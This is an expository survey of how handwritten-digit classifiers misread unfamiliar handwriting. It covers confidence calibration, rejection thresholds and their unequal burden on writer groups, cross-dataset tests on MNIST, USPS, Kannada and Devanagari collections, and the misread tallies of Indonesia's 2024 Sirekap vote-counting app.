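Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such a correction still works on altered images by rotating MNIST test digits or moving them sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for every method they tried, so they also used the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the ten probabilities and the correct answer. It penalises a wrong answer given with 99% confidence about three times as heavily as a wrong answer given with 55% confidence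 and the other 45% on the correct digit.

Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test digits, but on the altered ones its Brier score was worse than that of nearly every method except the uncorrected network. The best method treated each weight as a range of plausible values and averaged 300 predictions, each made with weights drawn from those ranges. It was the least accurate on ordinary digits but much less often confidently wrong on altered ones. Rotating a digit is a cruder change than writing it in a new form, so the experiment can't show how confident these networks would be about an eight drawn like a snowman.

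More direct evidence comes from Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*. They used MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and USPS, a collection of digits cut from ZIP Codes on American mail. They trained networks on two of the collections and measured the calibration error on the third. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the results were:

| Collection left out of training | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dong and colleagues' method |
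|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 22.9% | 22.7% | 8.1% |
| MNIST | 27.3% | 27.7% | 8.5% |
| House numbers | 61.9% | 61.3% | 21.5% |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference. The new method also trains on unlabelled images from the third collection. It adjusts the network so that images with the same confidence have the same estimated chance of being read correctly, whichever collection they come from. An earlier method did nearly as well on USPS and MNIST. Calibrating the network with labelled images from the third collection reduced the error to between 0.3% and 1.5%.

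The figures reflect all the differences between the collections, including how their makers prepared the images. They are also averages, so they could hide large errors on a rare form. The new method assumes that a given image represents the same digit everywhere, which is false for an American six that looks like a European four.

### Averaging several networks

Networks with different random starting weights often disagree about unfamiliar images, so averaging their probabilities can lower the confidence. Suppose five networks read an 8 drawn as two stacked circles. Three of them give 3 a probability of 99%, and the other two give 8 a probability of 99%. The average for 3 is about 60%, so the answer is still wrong, but the confidence is low enough to send the image to a person.

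According to Google PAIR, this happens because a network's answers are unconstrained on inputs unlike its training data. An unfamiliar eight is similar to digits that all five networks learned to read the same way, so the networks may well make the same mistake. If all five give three a probability of 99%, their average is also 99%.

Ovadia and colleagues found that averaging ten networks helped on MNIST, though another method did better. Averaging was the best method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they blurred and distorted in 80 ways. The median calibration error was 12.7% for a single network, 4.9% with temperature scaling and 3.7% for the average of ten. For the quarter of distortions with the highest errors, the errors were at least 28.8%, 18.0% and 11.0%, respectively. Averaging five networks gave most of the improvement. Doubling the number of filters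 in a single network didn't help on the stronger distortions.

Averaging several networks also improves calibration on images that changed for natural reasons. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including reading medical scans from other hospitals' machines. Averages of three networks were better calibrated on the new images than single networks, whichever confidence correction they used. Correcting each network before averaging worked better on new images, but correcting the average often worked better on familiar ones. A developer who tunes confidence on familiar digits may therefore choose the wrong procedure for unfamiliar ones.

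### Rejecting doubtful digits

Many systems reject digits whose confidence is below a chosen threshold and pass them to a person. Raising the threshold reduces the share of digits that the machine reads, and usually its error rate on that share. If e(0) is the error rate without rejection, r the share of digits rejected, and f(r) the share of all digits that are both rejected and misread, the error rate among the digits that remain is

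e(r) = (e(0) − f(r)) / (1 − r).

Suppose a system misreads 50 of 1,000 digits. If it rejects 100 digits, including 30 of the misread ones, 20 errors remain among the other 900, an error rate of 2.2%. A perfect rejection process would reject only the 50 misread digits and leave no errors.

Geist and Wilkinson examined how the systems at the 1992 Census conference performed as the share of rejected digits increased. Most of the curves closely followed the formula

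e(r) = ((e₀ − m) × exp(−r / r₀) + m) / (1 − r),

where e₀ is the starting error and m and r₀ describe how rejection reduces it. For AEG's system, e₀ was 3.47%, m was 0.11% and r₀ was 5.25%. The formula then gives an error rate of 1.5% after rejecting 5% of the digits, and 0.7% after rejecting 10%. Out of 10,000 digits, the first 500 that the system rejected would include about 206 errors, the next 500 about 80, and the 500 after that about 31. Each further reduction in error therefore costs more human work.

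The most accurate system had one of the least useful confidence measures. Its fitted error rate starts at 1.55% and falls only to 1.50% after it rejects a tenth of the digits. AEG's error rate at that point is less than half as high. A system with a low error rate therefore can't necessarily identify its mistakes.

Rejecting low-confidence readings can't remove errors made with high confidence. Suppose snowman eights make up 2% of all the digits from a group of writers, and a network misreads every one with 99% confidence. A confidence threshold of 95% might reject a tenth of the group's digits but none of these eights, which would then make up 2.2% of the accepted digits.

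Wilson and colleagues advised choosing the threshold on a sample that represents the actual job and is separate from the training data. An unrepresentative sample can lead to far more errors or rejections than expected. They also recommended rechecking the threshold periodically, which would help when a system starts receiving digits from new writers.

### Who bears the cost of rejection

If a classifier gives low confidence to an unusual form, it rejects more digits from the people who write that way. Suppose it rejects 1% of plain sevens and 20% of crossed ones. A postcode with two plain sevens then has about a 2% chance of at least one being rejected, compared with 36% for a postcode with two crossed sevens. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns more generally that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so leaving the uncertain cases to people does not affect all groups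 equally.

When a machine rejects only the digits it is unsure of, its confident misreadings get through. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that rejection can widen the gap in accuracy between groups even as average accuracy improves. In an invented example, a machine misreads 36 of 900 digits from familiar writers and 10 of 100 from unfamiliar ones. It rejects 50 digits from the first group, including 30 errors, and five from the second, including one error. Among the digits it accepts, the overall error rate is 1.6%, down from 4.6% before rejection. The rate falls from 4% to 0.7% for familiar writers, but only from 10% to 9.5% for unfamiliar ones.

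### Detecting unfamiliar forms

A system can use a separate detector for unfamiliar images in addition to the confidence score. Researchers often test such detectors on images that have no correct digit label, such as clothing or letters. Unlike those images, an eight written in an unfamiliar form has a correct label, and it is closer to the training data.

Hein and colleagues' results depended heavily on the choice of test images. With a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of MNIST digits, their ordinary network also accepted 12.1% of the clothing images and 37.4% of the letters. A network trained to have low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to raise its confidence, accepted only 0.3% of the clothing images but still 31.3% of the letters, so a test on clothing alone would have made the problem seem almost solved. Some letters, such as O, look exactly like digits, so no detector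 could reject all the letters.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on a classifier have a basic limitation because the classifier only needed to learn features that separate its own classes. Some of these detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is, and others measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a detector of the second kind ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the trained classes only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Similarly, the gapped eight and the zero have identical features in the invented classifier, so no detector that uses only those features could separate them.

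Ambiguity can also make a classifier uncertain. A familiar kind of digit halfway between a four and a nine should produce low confidence, while an unfamiliar eight may produce high confidence. More training data from the same source doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues point out that networks trained on unlimited data of one kind would stop disagreeing with each other, even though unfamiliar images would still exist.

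Developers also want a network to give the same answer when a writer changes the slant or adds a crossbar, but the better it does this, the less its output shows that the handwriting has changed. Flagging every unusual digit would send many correctly read ones to a person. Li and colleagues found that training a network to give low confidence to unrelated images cut its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes by more than 10%. A digit reader needs a way to reject the unusual digits that it misreads. *TrustLoRA* (2025) pursues this goal for other images and notes that earlier work on detecting failures typically overlooked such cases.

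Another approach tests whether a whole batch of images differs from the training data. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, a method from 2023 that works with fewer than 100 unlabelled images. It trains extra classifiers to agree with the original classifier on familiar data but disagree with it on the new batch. If the extra classifiers can easily do both, the training data probably did little to determine the original classifier's answers on that batch.

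Small changes remain hard to detect. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) compared three statistical tests on batches of 1,000 images. All three detected every case on MNIST in which both the images and the mix of digits had changed. When the change was the removal of classes, the best test detected 60% of cases and the other two at most 27%. If a group draws a fifth of its eights as snowmen, only about 20 images in such a batch would have the unfamiliar form, and these results don't suggest that the tests would reliably detect them.

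Even a successful batch test doesn't identify which digits the network misread. Someone has to label a sample of the new handwriting to find out, and the sample has to be large, because 500 random digits from this group would include only about ten snowman eights.

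## Testing classifiers on handwriting from other collections

The most direct way to find out how often a classifier misreads new writers' digits is a cross-dataset test, in which researchers train it on one collection and measure its error on labelled digits from another without retraining it. Grother did this in 1993 with digits from census staff and students, but both groups had filled in NIST forms in the United States. Later researchers compared collections from different countries, scripts and kinds of document. Error rates nearly always rose, often to ten times the MNIST figure, although new handwriting was only one of the reasons.

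### Three collections in one format

Seewald used MNIST, USPS and 3,689 digits that students at a lecture in 2005 had written into a regular grid. The students' training set came from 19 people and their test set from 17 others. Seewald converted USPS and the students' digits to the MNIST format and corrected the students' grey levels. A convolutional network of the LeNet-5 type, trained partly on warped copies of the digits, had these error rates:

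| Training digits | MNIST test | USPS test | Students' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 0.74% | 3.48% | 8.24% |
| USPS (7,291) | 4.25% | 3.08% | 27.56% |
| Students (1,893) | 21.43% | 30.0% | 5.73% |

The MNIST-trained network made almost five times as many errors on USPS as on MNIST, and eleven times as many on the students' digits. For each row, Seewald divided the average error on the two unfamiliar test sets by the error on the familiar one, which gives 7.9 for the first row. But this ratio also rises when the unfamiliar digits are harder to read than the familiar ones.

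Comparing the figures within a column avoids that problem. The USPS-trained network misread about 62 of the 2,007 USPS test digits, and the MNIST-trained network misread about 70. Most of the apparent loss on USPS therefore seems to come from difficult test digits, though a larger USPS training set might have widened the gap between the two networks. The USPS test set is also harder than the rest of USPS. The MNIST-trained network misread 1.72% of all 9,298 images, which works out to 1.2% of the images outside the test set.

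The students' digits show poor transfer more clearly. A network trained on 1,893 digits from the same lecture read new students' digits more accurately than one trained on 60,000 MNIST digits. The USPS-trained network did far worse than both, misreading 27.56% of the students' digits, although it read MNIST fairly well. Seewald worked in Vienna, so many of the students had probably learned to write a seven with a crossbar and a one with a long upstroke. That might explain the high error of a network trained on American mail, but Seewald does not report errors by digit or form.

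A shortage of training images can't explain the poor transfer from the students' digits to MNIST. Seewald also tried support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. One that used measurements of stroke direction instead of raw pixels reached 2% error on the MNIST test set after training on about 1,800 MNIST digits. The best support vector machine trained on the students' 1,893 digits misread 17.8% of the same test set.

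Seewald tested 11 combinations of classifier and image description, and none kept its usual accuracy on the other collections. The best on MNIST, a support vector machine with an error of 0.47%, misread 4.43% of USPS, more than the convolutional network did. Another, trained on USPS pixels, misread 81% of MNIST and 90% of the students' digits, no better than guessing. Allowing for small distortions in the distance measure cut the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on MNIST from 17.5% to 5.6% on USPS, but only from 19.2% to 13.5% on the students' digits. Small distortions evidently account for much of the difference between MNIST and USPS, at least for this method, but for less of the difference between MNIST and the students' digits.

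### Training on two collections and testing on the third

Seewald then combined two training sets and tested on the third collection. To give both equal weight, Seewald cut the larger set to the size of the smaller one, so any combination that included the students' digits had only about 3,800 images. These are the error rates on the collection left out, for the convolutional network and for the support vector machine that did best on average:

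| Training digits | Tested on | Convolutional network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS and students | MNIST | 7.03% | 5.94% |
| MNIST and students | USPS | 6.57% | 6.58% |
| MNIST and USPS | Students | 11.85% | 10.75% |

In Seewald's tables, the error on the unseen collection was higher than the average error on the other two for every classifier and combination. The text, however, describes errors as usually higher on the collections used in training. It also gives 5.94% for the support vector machine on USPS, apparently a repeat of the MNIST figure.

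Variety helped the support vector machine more than quantity did. It misread 14.7% of MNIST after training on 7,291 USPS digits, but only 5.9% after training on half as many digits from a mixture of USPS and students' handwriting. The convolutional network did worse with the mixture, misreading 7.0%, compared with 4.25% after training on the full USPS set. Perhaps the warped copies in its training data had already supplied some of the variety, so losing most of the USPS digits hurt more than adding the students' digits helped.

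More varied training data also reduced errors on handwriting from familiar sources. When Seewald added an equal number of MNIST digits to the students' digits, the network's error rate on new students' digits fell from 5.73% to 4.00%. But no combination came close to the error rates that classifiers reach on MNIST when trained on all of it.

Seewald called the classifiers brittle and offered two possible explanations. The classifiers might have learned peculiarities of a particular collection, or the collections might still have been prepared differently in undocumented ways. USPS digits, for instance, had been shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels before Seewald enlarged them, and enlarging an image does not restore lost detail.

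### A large gap without a new population

Comparing MNIST with EMNIST shows how much image preparation alone can matter. The digits in both datasets come from the same population of writers, but those in Cohen and colleagues' EMNIST fill more of the frame.

*SOAK* (Hocking, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) divided 70,000 digits from each of two collections, MNIST and EMNIST, into ten parts. It tested a classifier on each part after training on either the rest of that collection or the other collection. Training on the other collection raised the error by 36.7 to 38.8 percentage points. The increase was 73 to 75 points when EMNIST's digits were left on their sides, as its files store them. For comparison, switching between MNIST and pictures of clothing raised the error by 78 to 85 points. Training on MNIST and EMNIST together never gave a lower error than training on the test collection alone.

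The classifier was linear, meaning it used a weighted sum of the pixels, so it was especially sensitive to position. EMNIST digits put ink near the edge of the frame, where MNIST images are nearly always blank. A convolutional network would probably lose much less accuracy, but differences in digit placement could affect any cross-dataset test. If EMNIST's digits had come from another country, researchers could easily have blamed the whole gap on foreign handwriting.

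### Historical Swedish documents

In *An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings*, Hochuli, Britto and colleagues (2020) tested a program that finds and reads the digits in multi-digit numbers. They used NIST forms, bank cheques and ARDIS, a collection of numbers from historical Swedish documents, and report that the program compared favourably with earlier methods. Old documents differ from MNIST in their pens and paper as well as their handwriting, and neighbouring digits can touch, so errors on them can't be attributed to unfamiliar digit shapes alone.

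### Kannada numerals in Bangalore and California

*Kannada-MNIST* collected numerals from 65 people in Bangalore who used the Kannada script every day. Each person wrote every numeral 128 times. With the images split at random, so that the same people's digits appeared in both the training and test sets, a convolutional network read more than 99% of the test images correctly.

They then built a harder test from the digits of eight writers left out of training. To choose the writers, they ran an MNIST-trained network on three Kannada numerals that look like Western digits: the zero, and the three and seven, which resemble a Western two. They picked the eight people whose versions the network recognised least well. A network trained on 47 of the other writers classified about 97% of the test writers' digits correctly. The error rate rose from under 1% to about 3%, partly because the test writers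 were chosen for being unusually difficult.

A second test set, Dig-MNIST, contains 10,240 images of digits written by eight volunteers in Redwood City, California, many of whom had never seen the script before. The same network classified only 76.2% of the images correctly. This result doesn't measure how well the network reads unfamiliar Kannada handwriting in general, because people copying shapes that are new to them make mistakes that regular users of the script don't.

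The volunteers' inexperience did not cause all the errors. They had all written zeros for most of their lives, yet the share of zeros that the network recognised fell from 91% in the Bangalore test to 61% in the Californian one. The Californians also used smaller sheets and a different scanner, with the contrast set darker. Each cell of the grid was at most about 50 pixels wide in the scan, compared with about 110 in Bangalore. In a separate test, the network correctly read 84% of 1,280 digits written by one person. Most of the images it misread still looked like the right numeral to the researchers, but on closer inspection they found stray pixels and broken strokes in many of them, and thought these might explain the errors.

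The network's errors varied greatly from one numeral to another. It recognised 95% of the Californian fives but only 57% of the sevens. It also misread many other numerals as sixes, so only 55% of the images it labelled "six" were sixes.

### Devanagari digits in 2026

Recent networks still have high error rates on handwriting from other collections. Thapa and Karki (2026), in *Barnamala*, trained a compact convolutional network on DHCD, a collection of 46 Devanagari characters, including the ten digits, handwritten by school students. The network correctly classified 99.73% of DHCD's test characters. They then tested it on the digits in CMATERdb, which came from different writers and used different paper, scanners and image processing. They first reversed CMATERdb's brightness scale to match DHCD's and checked that no near-identical images appeared in both collections.

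A baseline network trained on DHCD's digits without distillation correctly classified 62.7% of the CMATERdb digits. A network trained with distillation correctly classified 76.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities produced by larger networks, in this case the average from nine of them, as well as the correct labels. These probabilities contain information about which other characters each image resembles. The improvement may not be due to distillation alone, because the baseline trained only on digits, while Thapa and Karki's main distilled network trained on all 46 characters.

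When they kept the distilled network's features and retrained only its last layer on CMATERdb digits, accuracy rose to 85.4%, so some of the original errors came from how the last layer used those features. Retraining the whole network raised accuracy to 97.8%, so the digits were readable at this resolution. Both improvements required labelled digits from the new collection, so they show how well the network can adapt, whereas the 62.7% and 76.6% show how well the networks read the new collection without training on it.

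Thapa and Karki also compared their network with MallaNet, which has almost 16 times as many weights. The two performed almost equally on DHCD but differed more on new collections. On 13,800 DHCD characters, their network made about 37 errors and MallaNet about 40. On the digits of a Nepali collection, their network scored 95.8% and MallaNet 58.9%. On a third collection, of 22,500 digits, their network scored 79.3% and MallaNet 72.6%.

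Handwriting may not be the main reason for that difference. Thapa and Karki found that MallaNet was also much worse on images with reduced contrast, reading 11.5% of them against 75.5%, and suggested that its fixed brightness adjustment made it vulnerable. The same weakness could have lowered its accuracy on the Nepali images, which came in a different file format and size. Handwriting is a more likely explanation for the errors on some Nepali letters. Both networks misread almost all the characters in four pairs of similar consonants, which Thapa and Karki attribute to differences in how people in India and Nepal write the strokes.

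Programs that read whole handwritten texts have similar trouble. *DRA-HTR* (2026) describes seven such models, each for a different collection. Each did well on its own collection, and four set new records. When tested on the other collections without retraining, the models nearly always had character error rates above 30%, even when both collections were in the same language. This figure doesn't apply to digit classifiers, because reading text is harder than classifying a single digit and historical documents differ in much besides handwriting.

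### Tax forms that reversed the MNIST ranking

In *From isolated handwritten characters to fields recognition* (2009), Kermorvant, Bianne and colleagues asked whether a method that does well on MNIST also does well on a practical task when it can train on data from that task. Their classifiers were trained on the same kind of form that they later read, so the errors don't show a failure to transfer to unfamiliar handwriting.

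The material was 36,337 Italian tax forms, each with a 16-character code, either printed or written in separate capitals and digits. Many forms were faint or distorted, and some had arrived by fax. Kermorvant and colleagues couldn't clean the images with their usual software, so they cut each code into 16 equal pieces and trained on the noisy digits as they were. These are the error rates when each training set had 60,000 images:

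| Method | MNIST | Tax forms |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.88% | 2.27% |
| Support vector machine | 1.43% | 9.67% |
| Nearest neighbours with image distortion | 0.86% | 11.57% |

The nearest-neighbour method and the convolutional network performed equally well on MNIST, but the nearest-neighbour method made five times as many errors as the network on the forms. With four times as many training images, the network's error rate halved to 1.14%, and the support vector machine's fell to 5.12%. Someone choosing by MNIST score could easily have picked the worst of the three methods for reading the forms.

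The error on new taxpayers' forms may be higher than the measured error, because Kermorvant and colleagues divided the digits at random. Each form supplied about seven digits, so the training and test sets could both contain digits from the same form, with the same pen, fax machine and damage.

### From single digits to whole numbers

In most uses, one misread digit makes the whole number wrong. Kermorvant and colleagues' character reader, which also had to handle letters, misread 5.4% of characters. If its errors were independent, it would get 1 − (1 − 0.054)¹⁶, or 59%, of the 16-character codes wrong. Rules about where letters and digits can appear reduced the share of misread codes to 31.4%, and using each code's final check character reduced it to 14.6%.

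Reading a number also requires finding its digits, which a test on single digits doesn't measure. Hochuli and colleagues trained an object detector on 197,000 single digits from NIST forms. The detector correctly read about 99% of single digits by other writers, but when shown a row of digits, it tended to find only one. After they retrained it on 365,000 artificial rows, it correctly read 97.1% of real numbers from the NIST forms, ranging from 98.6% of two-digit numbers to 95.8% of six-digit numbers. It sometimes missed a 1 that was more slanted than its neighbours or differed from them in height, and sometimes read a 4 as a 4 followed by a 1.

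Besides the artificial ZIP Codes, Wagstaff assembled cheque amounts and times of day, with 10,000 numbers of each kind, and used different writers for training and testing. The most accurate network misread 3.0% of the ZIP Codes, 3.3% of the amounts and 2.3% of the times. Half of the wrong ZIP Codes it produced don't exist, so a postal computer could detect them, but almost all of its wrong cheque amounts were possible amounts, which a similar check would miss. Another network misread more of the amounts, 4.6%, but its mistakes added up to less money, so which network is better depends on whether the number of mistakes or the money involved matters more.

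Wagstaff also grouped the ZIP Codes into sectors by their first two digits, which identify a part of the country. The best network's error ranged from 0% in a Vermont sector to 8% in one around Los Angeles. A support vector machine's error ranged from 1% in Massachusetts to 13% in Puerto Rico. Although the network was better overall, its error was 5 percentage points higher than the support vector machine's in a sector covering parts of Colorado and Wyoming. Wagstaff suggested that the postal service might use different models in different places.

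These differences are not evidence about regional handwriting, because Wagstaff assigned the writers to ZIP Codes at random. A classifier that often misreads zeros will do badly on Puerto Rico's codes, which all begin with two zeros, regardless of who wrote them. Many of the differences may also be due to chance. Two digits allow at most 100 sectors, so a typical sector has about 100 test codes. If the network's true error rate were 3% everywhere, a sector with 100 codes would have about a 1% chance of at least eight errors, so one such sector in the country would not be surprising. Detecting a real regional bias would require more codes per sector and digits written by people who live there.

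### Artificial damage and real writers

Collecting new handwriting takes time, so researchers often alter existing test images instead. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 kinds of change to the MNIST test digits. Some, such as noise and motion blur, imitate a bad camera or scanner. Others shift, rotate, shear or resize the digit, cover parts of it with splotches, or draw a zigzag or a dotted line across it. A simple convolutional network misread 0.78% of the original digits and 8.79% of the altered ones.

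That is close to the 8.24% that Seewald's MNIST-trained network misread in the students' test set, but the two figures measure different things, because MNIST-C keeps the original writers and their forms of each digit. Rotating a plain seven doesn't add a crossbar, and a zigzag drawn across its stem resembles one only by chance. A network could read every image in MNIST-C correctly and still misread all crossed sevens. The size of the drop also depends partly on how Mu and Gilmer designed the test, since they chose to make each change strong enough to cause errors while leaving the digit readable.

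Artificial changes let us compare the same digit with and without the change. If the network reads the original correctly but misreads the blurred copy, the blur caused the error. Cross-dataset tests can't isolate the cause as clearly, because new writers usually come with new paper and scanners.

Mu and Gilmer's results also suggest that training on some kinds of change helps little with others. They began with a longer list of 31 changes, trained the network on 30 and tested it on the one left out. On average, accuracy on the omitted change rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, whereas training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%. Three networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to the pixels had more than twice the ordinary network's error rate on MNIST-C. If resistance to one kind of artificial change doesn't carry over to another, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to new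 handwriting. Thapa and Karki's comparison is consistent with this. Their network was much better than MallaNet on blurred and low-contrast characters but worse on noisy ones, at 54.7% against 66.9%.

### What a sound test requires

Developers testing a classifier on new handwriting should keep the test writers out of the training data. The Kannada results suggest that dividing digits at random isn't enough, because the training data then includes examples of each test writer's habits. If developers use one group of writers to choose between two networks, they need another group to measure the chosen network's error.

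The new images should go through the same program as the training images, from the scan onwards, and the new writers should use the same forms, pens and scanner if possible. If the new collection already exists as small, processed images, as USPS does, nobody can fully undo that processing. In that case, it helps to train a second classifier on some of the new writers and test both classifiers on the rest. If the second does no better than the first, those digits are probably just hard to read. If it does much better, something about the collection is unfamiliar to the first classifier, though that may be the scanner rather than the handwriting.

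People should also read the same images, at the same size and without seeing the neighbouring digits. Otherwise nobody knows how many errors involve legible digits. If a classifier misreads 8% of the images and readers disagree on a quarter of those, it has misread clear handwriting in only 6% of the images. Human readers can also find wrong labels. In the DHCD test set, all 16 networks that Thapa and Karki compared misread the same 11 characters with high confidence. Thapa and Karki blame wrong labels and ambiguous shapes, which several Devanagari readers could confirm or rule out in a few minutes. The readers should include people who grew up with the writers' way of forming digits and people who didn't, since a 1 with a long upstroke may be clear only to the first group.

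An average error needs a breakdown by writer because one person's digits tend to be right or wrong together. Seewald's test set has 1,796 digits but only 17 writers. If a test has n digits, m from each writer, and ρ is the correlation between errors on digits by the same person, it is about as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

digits by different people. With a correlation of just 0.05, an assumed value, the students' 1,796 digits would be worth about 290. The plausible range for the network's true error on such students would then be roughly 5% to 11%, instead of the 7% to 9.5% that the number of digits suggests. For a fixed number of digits, it is better to collect a few from each of many people.

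Measuring the error on each form takes more planning, because a random sample contains few examples of a rare form. If a classifier reads 60 crossed sevens by 60 different people without a mistake, its error rate on crossed sevens is probably below 5%, since a classifier with a 5% error rate would do this only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If crossed sevens make up 1% of a population's digits, a random sample would need about 6,000 digits to include 60 of them. It is easier to look for people who write the form, collect enough examples, and then weight each form's error rate by how common the form is among the people whose digits the classifier will read.

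None of these cross-dataset tests reports errors separately for each way of writing a digit. The Kannada results come closest, with a figure for each numeral, but these figures still combine different shapes. Many of the Bangalore volunteers wrote the six in one of two shapes, the textbook one or a mirror image of a Western three, and some used both. The network recognised 97% of the sixes by the eight test writers from Bangalore and 79% of those from California, but neither figure shows whether it had trouble with one shape or both.

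## Misread vote tallies in Indonesia's 2024 election

On 14 February 2024, Indonesians voted for a president and several legislatures at more than 820,000 polling stations, where staff counted the ballots and handwrote the results on paper. A new phone app called Sirekap read the figures from photographs so that the public could see them quickly. For *Indonesia rushed out a vote-counting app for this year's election*, an article on the news site Rest of World, Anindya (2024) interviewed one of the app's developers, Yudistira Dwi Wardhana Asnar of the Bandung Institute of Technology. The developers had trained the app on MNIST and on handwriting samples they gathered themselves. On election day, polling staff posted screenshots of tallies that the app had got badly wrong.

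Officials add up the paper tallies in stages, from the district to the national level. Only that count is legally valid, so the official result did not depend on the app. But the website showed inflated figures during the weeks before the official result, and both losing presidential candidates later made Sirekap a central issue in their lawsuits.

### From the tally sheet to the website

DKPP's *Salinan Putusan 53 Tahun 2024 KPU RI* (2024), a ruling by Indonesia's election ethics council, describes how the tallies were digitized. Polling staff wrote each candidate's votes on a large sheet, the C1 form, in squared digits like those on a digital display. They photographed the sheet with a registered phone, and an app converted the photograph into numbers. A public website then showed both, so anyone could compare them. The app couldn't read a crossed-out figure with a correction beside it,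 so staff had to cover mistakes with correction fluid.

Polling staff could not correct the app's reading of the presidential results. They could only mark it as right or wrong and leave any correction to the election commission's district or city office, commissioner Betty Epsilon Idroos explained in VOI's *KPU Says 1,223 TPS Still Wrong Conversion Of Presidential Election Results* (2024). The commission told the ethics council that it wanted to preserve the original figures. In the legislative elections, staff could edit the readings.

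Some staff had never practised with the app. One official told Anindya that it wasn't ready during their training, so they had only gone through a document about it.

### Why the error counts differ

The commission first reported errors at 2,325 polling stations, or 0.65% of the 358,775 that had uploaded results. Its chair announced the figure on 15 February, according to Rumah Pemilu's *KPU Acknowledges Mistake in Sirekap Data Conversion* (2024). Four days later, VOI reported, 1,223 of 586,646 stations still had wrong figures, or 0.2%. The number fell because officials were correcting errors, so the drop doesn't show that the app had become more accurate.

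Both figures include only errors that the commission's system had flagged. The commissioners told the ethics council that they could not know about misreadings the system missed. By 27 February, according to VOI's *KPU Has Corrected The Anomaly Data For The 2024 Presidential Election* (2024), the commission had corrected the presidential figures for 154,541 stations, more than 60 times its first count. If about 600,000 stations had reported by then, about a quarter had needed correction. Some of these "anomalies" may not have been misread digits, but this total probably gives the closest estimate of the app's original error rate. The commission had corrected far fewer stations for the two national legislative chambers, 13,767 and 16,450, perhaps because polling staff had already fixed many of those readings.

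Volunteer monitors looked for errors on the website. Anindya reports that one group, Kawal Pemilu, documented 7,681 discrepancies. Another, JagaSuara 2024, found errors at about 19,000 stations, according to Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* (2024). The commission had corrected 3,075 of these but not the other 16,095. Sirekap had data from 78.8% of stations when the commission declared the result, so JagaSuara's figure is about 3% of those stations. It includes some results filed under the wrong polling station.

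The monitors' total is lower than 154,541 probably because they mainly saw what remained on the website after many corrections. It is higher than the commission's early figures because the monitors could find errors the commission's system had missed.

JagaSuara found tallies that were too high and too low for all three candidates. Altogether, 11,032 were too high, by an average of 123 votes, and 13,801 were too low, by an average of 32. Random misreadings can produce this imbalance. A misreading can take at most 17 votes from a candidate who has 17, but a wrong digit in the hundreds box can add as many as 900. The errors therefore inflated every candidate's total without anyone favouring one of them.

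### The testimony to the Constitutional Court

On 3 April, the commission called Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, a professor of information technology, as an expert witness in the lawsuits over the result. *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (MKRI, 2024), the Constitutional Court's report of the hearing, summarises his testimony.

Marsudi described three problems. Handwriting differed between the 822,000 polling stations, for example in whether fours were open or closed. The digit reader was expected to be 99% accurate, but in practice it reached 93% at most. Staff also used their own phone cameras, which made some images clear and others dark or yellowish. Folded paper could also cause misreadings. Marsudi recommended that people verify the readings before the commission publishes them.

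Even 99% accuracy would have led to errors at tens of thousands of stations. Each station reported tallies for three candidates, with three boxes for each tally. If the 99% applies to single boxes and errors are independent, the share of stations with at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%,

or about 71,000 stations. With 93% accuracy, it rises to 48%. If the percentages apply to whole tallies instead, the shares are 3% and 20%. The court's report does not specify which Marsudi meant. For comparison, if a quarter of stations needed a correction, the app read about 97% of the boxes correctly.

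### How far handwriting explains the errors

In Antara's *KPU klaim salah input Sirekap karena kesalahan manusia dan sistem* (2024), another commissioner, Idham Holik, gave the examples of a 3 misread as an 8 and a 2 misread as a 7. Unusual handwriting could cause both errors, but so could a poor image. A 3 looks like an 8 if a shadow closes the two gaps on its left, and a 2 looks much like a 7 if a fold hides its bottom stroke.

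MNIST contains both open and closed fours, so Marsudi's fours are not clear evidence of unfamiliar handwriting either. The squared digits the commission prescribed may have been less familiar to the app, since MNIST's writers had no such instruction. The commission told the ethics council that the app often misread digits even when staff wrote them as required. Whether the squared style caused these errors depends on how many squared digits the developers' own samples included.

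Published examples of misread tallies provide better evidence. Reliubun (2024), in *KPU admits Sirekap app inaccurately reads vote data*, reported three from one polling station in Cianjur, West Java. The national election supervisor gave the ethics council nine more, from six stations:

| Votes on the sheet | Votes on the website | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 84, 17, 39 | 884, 817, 839 | An 8 appeared in front |
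| 74, 16 | 748, 160 | A digit appeared at the end |
| 47, 173 | 7, 73 | The first digit disappeared |
| 112, 130, 167, 29 | 222, 830, 757, 24 | One or two digits changed |
| 136 | 136,188 | Three digits appeared at the end |

In eight of the 12 tallies, the number of digits changed, which can't happen if the app only mistakes one digit for another. A tally of 84 leaves the first of the three boxes unused. If the app has to choose one of ten digits for every box, it will also assign a digit to a box that is empty or contains a cross. A cross looks quite similar to an 8, whose strokes also cross in the middle.

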